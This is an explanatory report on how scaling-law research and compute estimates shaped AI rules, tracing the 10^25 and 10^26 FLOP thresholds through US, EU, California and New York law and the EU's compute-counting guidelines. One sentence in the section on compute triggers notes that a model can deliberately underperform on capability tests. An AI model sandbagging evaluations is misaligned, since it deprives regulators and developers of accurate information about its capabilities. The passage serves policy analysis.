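# How technical AI research has shaped AI policy, and how policy has created demand for technical work: case studies

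## The laws, the terms and the evidence needed to claim influence

Technical AI research and AI policy have shaped each other closely since about 2023, when governments began writing rules for the most capable AI models. Researchers supplied numbers, tests and definitions that officials copied into law. Officials also demanded measurements and checks for which no reliable method existed, which gave researchers new problems and sometimes funding to work on them. Understanding these cases requires some technical vocabulary and some knowledge of which rules apply to whom. It also requires caution, because a paper that resembles a later law may not have influenced it.

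### Models, training and evaluations

The AI models these rules cover are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or sound and produce an output. The output depends on billions of numbers called weights. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

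Training sets those numbers, which start out random. The developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict the next fragment, measure the error, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. The developer then usually runs further rounds that reward the model for useful or correct answers.

A model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This unit is easily confused with FLOPS, with a capital S, which usually means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines the legal unit as the per-second rate, but the laws count total operations.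 A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model or its developer. Laws usually use such thresholds to identify a "frontier model", which in ordinary speech means a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time.

Training compute measures the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. An evaluation measures this more directly. A tester gives the finished model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores the results. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen.

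Test results depend heavily on the conditions of testing. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and a tester with two days may miss an ability that a determined user finds in a month. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR, report that the European Union's code therefore recommends at least twenty business days of access before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with most of its refusals removed.

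### What gives each kind of rule its force

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds the people or companies it covers, courts enforce it, and it normally stands until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The EU's AI Act is technically a "regulation", but it works the same way and applies directly in every member state.

An executive order is much weaker. It is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on very large training runs. The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature, as President Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office.

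The same weakness now limits the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and cut off states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. It did not repeal any state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Butler has taken a side in the dispute, but the order's reliance on lawsuits also suggests that it could not have eliminated the laws by itself.

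A technical standard is a standards body's document on how to do or measure something. It usually binds nobody until a law refers to it, and the reference can be indirect. New York's act requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a plan that links tested capabilities to the safeguards the developer will then apply. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. So if a framework includes a requirement that an engineer drafted for a voluntary standard, the state attorney general can sue the developer for breaking it.

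Voluntary codes differ in how voluntary they are. Companies may sign or refuse the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the AI Act binds them either way. The Act imposes four broadly worded duties on providers of the most powerful models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity), and the Code sets out steps a provider can take to show that it meets them. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance by other adequate means. According to European Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, this involves, for instance, a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with a code that the authorities have found adequate, and the company may receive more requests for information.

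The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which twenty companies signed, are voluntary and have no law behind them. Anthropic acted consistently with them when it withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision.

The main instruments stood as follows in December 2026.

| Instrument | Kind and date | Status in December 2026 |
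|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Executive order, October 2023 | Void since President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU) | Regulation, June 2024 | In force; Commission enforcement for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary code under the AI Act, July 2025 | In use; signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
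| SB 53 (California) | Statute, September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Statute, December 2025; final text March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Interim measures on generative AI (China) | Binding administrative rules, July 2023 | In force since August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Recommended national standard, April 2025 | In effect since November 2025 |

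The table includes no federal US statute because Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. For now, the binding American rules on frontier models are state rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as moving ahead without a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November so that it would override only state laws less stringent than the bill.

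A policy can have influence without legal force. Executive Order 14110 no longer binds anyone, but according to CSIS, its compute threshold is still the reference point for most state bills. CSIS also says the threshold was a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were settling their own rules around the time of the order.

### Two directions of influence

Research shapes policy in three steps. First, somebody measures something or proposes a method. Then a carrier brings that finding to the people drafting a rule. The carrier may be an adviser, an expert report, a company's comment letter or, very often, an earlier law. Finally, the drafters write some version of the finding into their text. Qualifications tend to drop out at the second step. A researcher's rough estimate for one family of models can reach a legislature as a number without its caveats, and a drafter who copies that number from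 another law may never have seen the research.

Policy shapes research when a rule imposes a duty that nobody yet knows how to perform to a satisfactory standard, so that either a government pays for the missing method or companies have to find one in order to comply. Both are beginning to happen in US states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state's new oversight office review the frameworks that companies submit. In Illinois, SB 315 will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027, and somebody will have to work out what the auditors should check.

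### Three grades of evidence, and one question they leave open

The weakest and most common evidence of influence is *sequence only*, meaning that the research came before the rule and resembles it. This makes it unlikely that the rule inspired the research, but it establishes very little else. AI researchers publish so much that almost every rule resembles some earlier paper. The research and the rule may also share a cause. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted researchers and legislators to think about the same problems in the same months, so their conclusions were likely to be somewhat alike.

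*Shared people* is better evidence. Someone who did the research also advised on the rule or drafted it, so the finding could certainly have reached the people writing the rule. CSIS gives two cases. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, and shortly afterwards began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote California's official report on frontier AI.

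An overlap of this kind does not show whether a particular finding changed the text, because advisers bring loyalties and a general outlook as well as their papers, and they work with others who do the same. The overlap also weakens the argument that a measure must be sound because Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all adopted it. CSIS attributes the similarity of these regimes to "coevolution" among much the same companies, academics and civil society groups, and if that is right, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

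A *documented link* exists where the rule or its official papers cite the research, or where a drafter describes relying on it. This is generally the best evidence available. It shows that the drafters knew of the work and were willing to be seen relying on it, but it does not prove that the work influenced them. Officials also cite experts to justify what they have already decided, and a drafter looking back has some reason to remember research playing a larger role than it did.

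These grades rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the influence. Statutes rarely cite research, and much EU negotiation happens in private, so a finding could have decided the outcome even if the only evidence of its influence is its publication date.

Even the highest grade does not show whether the rule would have looked the same without the research, because nobody can run a negotiation twice. Partial substitutes include comparing drafts from before and after the research reached the drafters, and looking for a peculiar detail, such as an exact figure or an odd definition, that the research explains and ordinary bargaining would not. If legislators elsewhere wrote the same provision with no access to the research, the claim of influence matters much less. The same question applies to influence in the opposite direction, because a laboratory may cite a new law as its reason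 for work that it would have done anyway.

California's SB 53 is a good test case. In 2024 the state legislature passed its predecessor, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces his reasons. He agreed that the state had to act before a catastrophe, but insisted that any solution be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up of academics and other experts. So the case starts with policy creating a demand for research. The group published its report in June 2025, and Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, that September.

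The link from the report to the statute is about as well documented as such links get. The California Legislature named the group in the statute's opening findings and declared that it "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". In the signing announcement, the Governor of California (2025) also referred to the report, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for working with him to refine the bill.

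Comparing drafts gives weaker evidence of the report's influence. The report recommended protections for whistleblowers, which SB 53 contains, but SB 1047 had included them before the group existed. The report also proposed third-party evaluations. In July 2025, a month after it appeared, legislators added a requirement that developers retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the bill reached the governor. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. The addition is consistent with the report's influence, but the only evidence is that it came after the report. CSIS links the removal to industry opposition. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's most disputed provision, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS links that omission to pressure from companies and other stakeholders.

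The report's most plausible effect was to change Newsom's position. He had said publicly what kind of evidence he lacked, and the working group supplied something he could treat as that evidence. But he might well have signed an equally light bill with no report behind it, and nothing in the official papers rules that out.

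## How scaling-law research led to the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds

Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and California and New York have since put it into statute. The threshold rests on the empirical claim that models trained with more computation can do more. The research behind that claim was about predicting text and allocating engineering budgets well, so its findings are narrower than the claim about capabilities on which the laws depend.

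### What the scaling laws measure

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters, or weights, to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss. The loss depended strongly on model size, data and training compute, but hardly at all on the shape of the network. It followed a power law in each of the three: multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. Such relationships are called scaling laws.

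For a developer who divides compute sensibly between model size and data, the relation was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it buys a reduction of about 11%. Doubling the compute buys a little over 3%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much, which is about a million.

These are poor returns, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. The result was valuable because the trend was regular across many orders of magnitude, so a developer could forecast the loss of a large model from small ones before paying to train it. A legal threshold relies on the same kind of extrapolation, but over a much larger range. On the paper's standard training schedule, its largest model would have needed about 10^21 operations, and 10^26 is nearly 100,000 times more. *From Approximation to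 Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental settings and that the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Developers broadly followed this advice and trained several of the largest models of the next two years, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

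The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go on a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times more data. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which a developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows why the balance matters:

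loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little data. A developer who keeps increasing N without increasing D eventually gains little, because the second term is already small.

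To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

A legal threshold based on parameters would have rated Gopher four times as high as Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla performed better. A threshold based on compute would have rated them equally. Compute is therefore a guide to performance only among developers who use it about equally well, and developers can have commercial reasons not to minimise loss for a given compute budget. The Chinchilla result is often reduced to a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now go far past that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024),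 an attempt to replicate the work, notes that other researchers have confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, but found that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

### From a formula to a number on a chart

The scaling papers also supplied a simple way to calculate training compute. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

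training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calculates that training a model with about 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This figure leaves out the attention computation, which usually adds less than 10% for models of that kind.

The formula needs one adjustment for a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting only those active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, and the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training on 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model well over the EU's threshold.

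The table compares some well-known models with the two legal thresholds. The figure for Google's PaLM comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The last two rows show how large a model a developer could train with exactly each threshold amount of compute, following the 20-token rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
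| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 20-token model at the EU threshold | about 290 billion | about 5.8 trillion | 10^25 |
| 20-token model at the US threshold | about 910 billion | about 18 trillion | 10^26 |

To set a sensible threshold, officials also needed to know how fast the training compute of the largest models was growing. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published an early series of estimates in 2018. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled a larger one in 2022, and the research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public database of such estimates. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use Epoch's data to show that training compute for notable models doubled about every two years until around 2010 and has since doubled about every six months, or fourfold each year.

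It was unclear how long the trend could last. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 2018 analysis of OpenAI's data that estimated it could continue for at most another 3.5 to 10 years. When the analysis was repeated in 2022 with more comprehensive data, the estimate rose to between 8 and 18 years.

If training compute grows fourfold each year, it grows tenfold in about twenty months. Someone extrapolating from PaLM in 2022 would have expected a model at 10^25 about a year later and one at 10^26 in under three years. The first forecast was about right, since outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, above 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024.

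When the Biden administration issued its order in October 2023, no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations, and the largest were perhaps a year or two from reaching that level. A drafter who wanted to exempt existing models but cover the next generation had very few round numbers to choose from. A threshold of 10^25 would already have covered GPT-4, and one of 10^27 would have delayed any reporting by almost two more years. This makes it harder to claim that the number came from a particular paper.

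### How 10^26 reached the executive order

The obvious candidate for the source of the order's 10^26 threshold is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper from July 2023, three months before the order. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, requirements to register and report them, and ways to enforce both. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. An appendix discussed how a law might define the models it covered. One simple approach was to treat any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. A page later, the paper suggested exempting everything below "(say)" the same figure. A footnote put the cost of that much compute at nearly $100 million or more.

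They did not argue for 10^26 over any other number. They said they had no definite recommendation and that none of the definitions they had considered seemed fully satisfying. A second appendix set out the scaling-law literature as grounds for linking compute to capability. This documents a link between scaling research and the policy proposal, at least for the general idea.

Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, so the cluster rule covered facilities that could train a reportable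 model within weeks. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, mistakenly describes the 10^26 figure as operations per second, which would be the speed of a million such clusters.

The order gave no reason for either number. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, so its own figures were provisional. The best evidence of how they got there is about who was involved, and much of it comes from opponents of the policy. In a letter released through the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, asked the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, to explain its part in drafting the order. The letter is hostile, and its description of Section 4 as a plan to control speech is hard to reconcile with a rule about reporting training runs, but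 its claims about the drafting can be assessed separately. Cruz wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged helping the White House, and cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

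Matheny had other connections to the administration. According to his official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022. CSET researchers had published a study of compute trends in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that, while at the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The newspaper obtained the hiring documents under freedom-of-information law. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

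People in the White House therefore very likely knew the research on compute. The order's decision to use a compute threshold at all gets the grade "shared people", although the known overlap is mostly of institutions, not of individuals who wrote a specific paper and drafted a specific clause. The number itself gets the grade "sequence only", because even if Politico's account is right in every detail, it shows only that RAND staff were involved in drafting the section that contained 10^26. They may have proposed the figure, taken it from Anderljung and colleagues, or used a widely seen chart to pick the first round number above GPT-4's training compute.

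The 10^26 threshold's later reputation is stronger than its original basis. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says 10^26 has "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. For the approach of tying scrutiny to compute, it cites Heim and Koessler's paper among other works, but that paper came out after the executive order and so cannot have informed it.

### Why the EU's number is ten times lower

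EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after the American order. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to CSIS, the American threshold was a benchmark for the negotiators, which may explain why they expressed theirs in the same unit but not why they set it ten times lower.

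Heim and Koessler offer the most plausible explanation for the difference between the two thresholds. They distinguish models above the frontier, which in mid-2024 meant 10^26 to 10^27 operations, from models at the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26. The American order targeted the first group, which might have abilities nobody had yet seen. The AI Act also targets the second, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a threshold that excluded GPT-4 would have made little sense. The EU's threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to outside estimates, and Inflection-2, according to its developer's reported compute.

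This is two outside researchers' interpretation of the finished text, not a negotiator's recollection. It shows only that scaling research and the compute charts came before the choice of 10^25, not that they determined it. But it does explain the gap between the two numbers without assuming that either side got the science wrong. The US government wanted advance notice of models that did not exist yet, while the EU wanted to regulate the best ones already on sale.

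Crossing the order's threshold mainly triggered reporting requirements, whereas crossing the AI Act's threshold brings substantive duties. A provider may still try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its data and number of users, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

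### Is compute a good trigger?

The case for using compute as a trigger requires only that it be better than the alternatives for deciding, early and with little effort, which developers should have to report on their models and test them, even if it is not a good measure of danger. Supporters argue that compute is easy to measure, that developers know it before training starts, that they cannot easily hide or avoid it, and that a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. Each of these claims is at least partly true. But these advantages would not matter if compute had little to do with risk, and the best-known critique challenged the link between the two.

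In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. She called compute thresholds as governments had implemented them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker had also co-authored the 2023 white paper that suggested the 10^26 threshold, though its listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

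Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Scaling laws cover only the first of these correlations. The link between loss and capability can be erratic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps are an artefact of marking answers right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a binary outcome is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On either view, nobody can predict from an 11% fall in loss what a model will newly be able to do. The link between capability and risk depends on factors outside the model,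 such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

The erratic link between loss and capability supports Hooker's case, because it means there is no scientific reason to think that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at a third or three times that figure. But it is also the best argument for having a threshold. If researchers cannot predict what a much larger model will do, somebody should examine each model that is larger than any before it. That argument supports a threshold that moves with the frontier rather than one that stays fixed for years.

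The claim that compute is easy to measure is mostly right. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer can add up its chips and hours, or use the 6ND formula. There is still no standard method, and people disagree about how to count fine-tuning and other later training. Heim and Koessler consider these details unimportant while compute is growing fourfold a year, and for most purposes they are right, because a 50% error equals less than four months of growth. The details may still matter to a company whose model falls just below a threshold.

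Developers also generally know how much compute a training run will use before they start it, because a large run is too expensive to begin without a plan. This is compute's clearest advantage over capability tests, which can only be run once there is a model to test. Tests are also easier to game, since a company can choose favourable ones or have a model deliberately underperform.

Compute thresholds are hard to evade deliberately, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A developer who cuts compute to escape the law without improving its methods will get a weaker model, and cloud providers can check how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design. However, the Institute for Law & AI article cites estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability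 that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have required only 10^25 by the spring of 2026. Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress, not circumvention. That fairly describes the developer's motives, but it does not help a regulator trying to catch models with a given level of ability.

Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. The order and the AI Act instead each set a fixed number and left officials to update it.

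It is unclear whether officials should raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it would keep it at roughly the same level of capability, but would also bring in universities and small companies, which weakens the claim that the rule affects only a few firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they acknowledge is optimistic. They also report that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles about every two years, which makes a given run ten times cheaper in about seven years. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more firms each year, and regulators may want to raise it, especially if testing shows that the models just above it are harmless.

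Heim and Koessler respond to all these difficulties mainly by arguing that a compute threshold should be only an "initial filter" that picks out models for reporting and testing. The test results then determine what precautions the developer must take. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds burden harmless models, because a developer whose model turns out to be safe has lost some time and money on evaluation but may then drop the extra safeguards.

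Using the threshold as a first filter is a much weaker answer to the complaint that it misses dangerous models. Second-stage capability tests cannot catch the models the filter misses, because the law never requires those tests for a model below the threshold. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against laws that use compute alone and weakest against the AI Act, which also allows smaller models to be classified individually. Lawyers writing in the JOLT Digest (2026) accept that rules for only some models need clear criteria, since a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty, but they question whether FLOP is the right metric. So far, none of the usual alternatives serves the same purpose, because parameter counts mislead, user numbers are available only after release, and capability scores require the testing that the threshold is supposed to trigger.

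### The number in state law

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that passed also required that the model cost at least $100 million to train. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated about the same cost for 10^26 operations, but $100 million is another round number and is easy to calculate independently, so it may not have come from their estimate. The cost condition keeps cheap runs outside the law as chips improve, which a fixed compute threshold alone would not do.

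The bill's opponents treated the threshold as an attempt to regulate mathematics. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. Wiener, a drafter of the bill, explained the number in a letter to Horowitz's firm, quoted by ABC News. He wrote that a threshold of 10^26 was "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. Developers had already tested the public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and all of those models were below the threshold.

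This was a reasonable defence of the bill in 2024. It is also a documented reason for setting the threshold above the models of the day, although it would have justified a somewhat lower figure equally well. But it relied on tests of particular models, so it gave no reason to exempt a later model that used better methods to do more with the same compute. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, was already arguing that such improvements were making the metric obsolete. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their drafters wanted, but called compute "sort of the best thing we have".

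Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It dropped the $100 million training cost criterion and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act began with the same compute and cost thresholds as SB 1047, but its final text follows SB 53's approach.

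The origin of the state thresholds is easy to document because the states copied from a federal order and then from each other. But they did not copy the order's power to revise the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to pass another bill to change it.

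## Counting training compute after it became a legal duty

The AI Act places duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company whose model is near that threshold has to know which operations count. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

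But the Act gives no method for counting training compute. Its preamble says only that the total includes activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first training run on general data, and synthetic data is training data that a model has generated.

### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled this gap in July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They do not bind companies, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how this rule applies to particular activities. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger,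 "parent" model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
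| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and other diagnostic tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |

Some of these distinctions are fine. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. But if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of the compute counts, since the final model benefits only from what the engineers learned.

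Providers may estimate the total in any way they like, and the guidelines describe two. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = N × L × H × U

The first way to count training compute under the guidelines is to multiply the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, which at 50% utilisation comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The second way is to count six operations per parameter per token, a formula for which the guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper. Scaling research therefore has a documented link to the counting rule, but not to the threshold itself.

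The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must make its first estimate before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

### The 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule

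The AI Act also places lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, on providers of all general-purpose models. The Act's definition of these models has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added one. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission derived its threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations from a line in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got values between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission explains that its earlier sample included models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely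 for research, which it came to consider unrepresentative. Changing the sample raised the threshold tenfold. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider, with its own legal responsibilities, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

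Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A second company then fine-tunes all the weights on 2 trillion more tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold of one third of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the second company does not become a provider.

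The second company's duties depend on what it can find out about the developer's training run. If the developer has kept its training compute secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same fine-tuned model is above it. The second company then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate its risks.

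California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total for the model in the example is about 4.1 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26. If the original run had used 9.6 × 10^25, the same fine-tuning would have added only 5% but pushed the total over the threshold.

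The EU's relative rule avoids that result but appears to leave another gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the first company's model is below the threshold and the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a similar loophole in President Biden's executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. They found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute, and recommended counting it above 15%.

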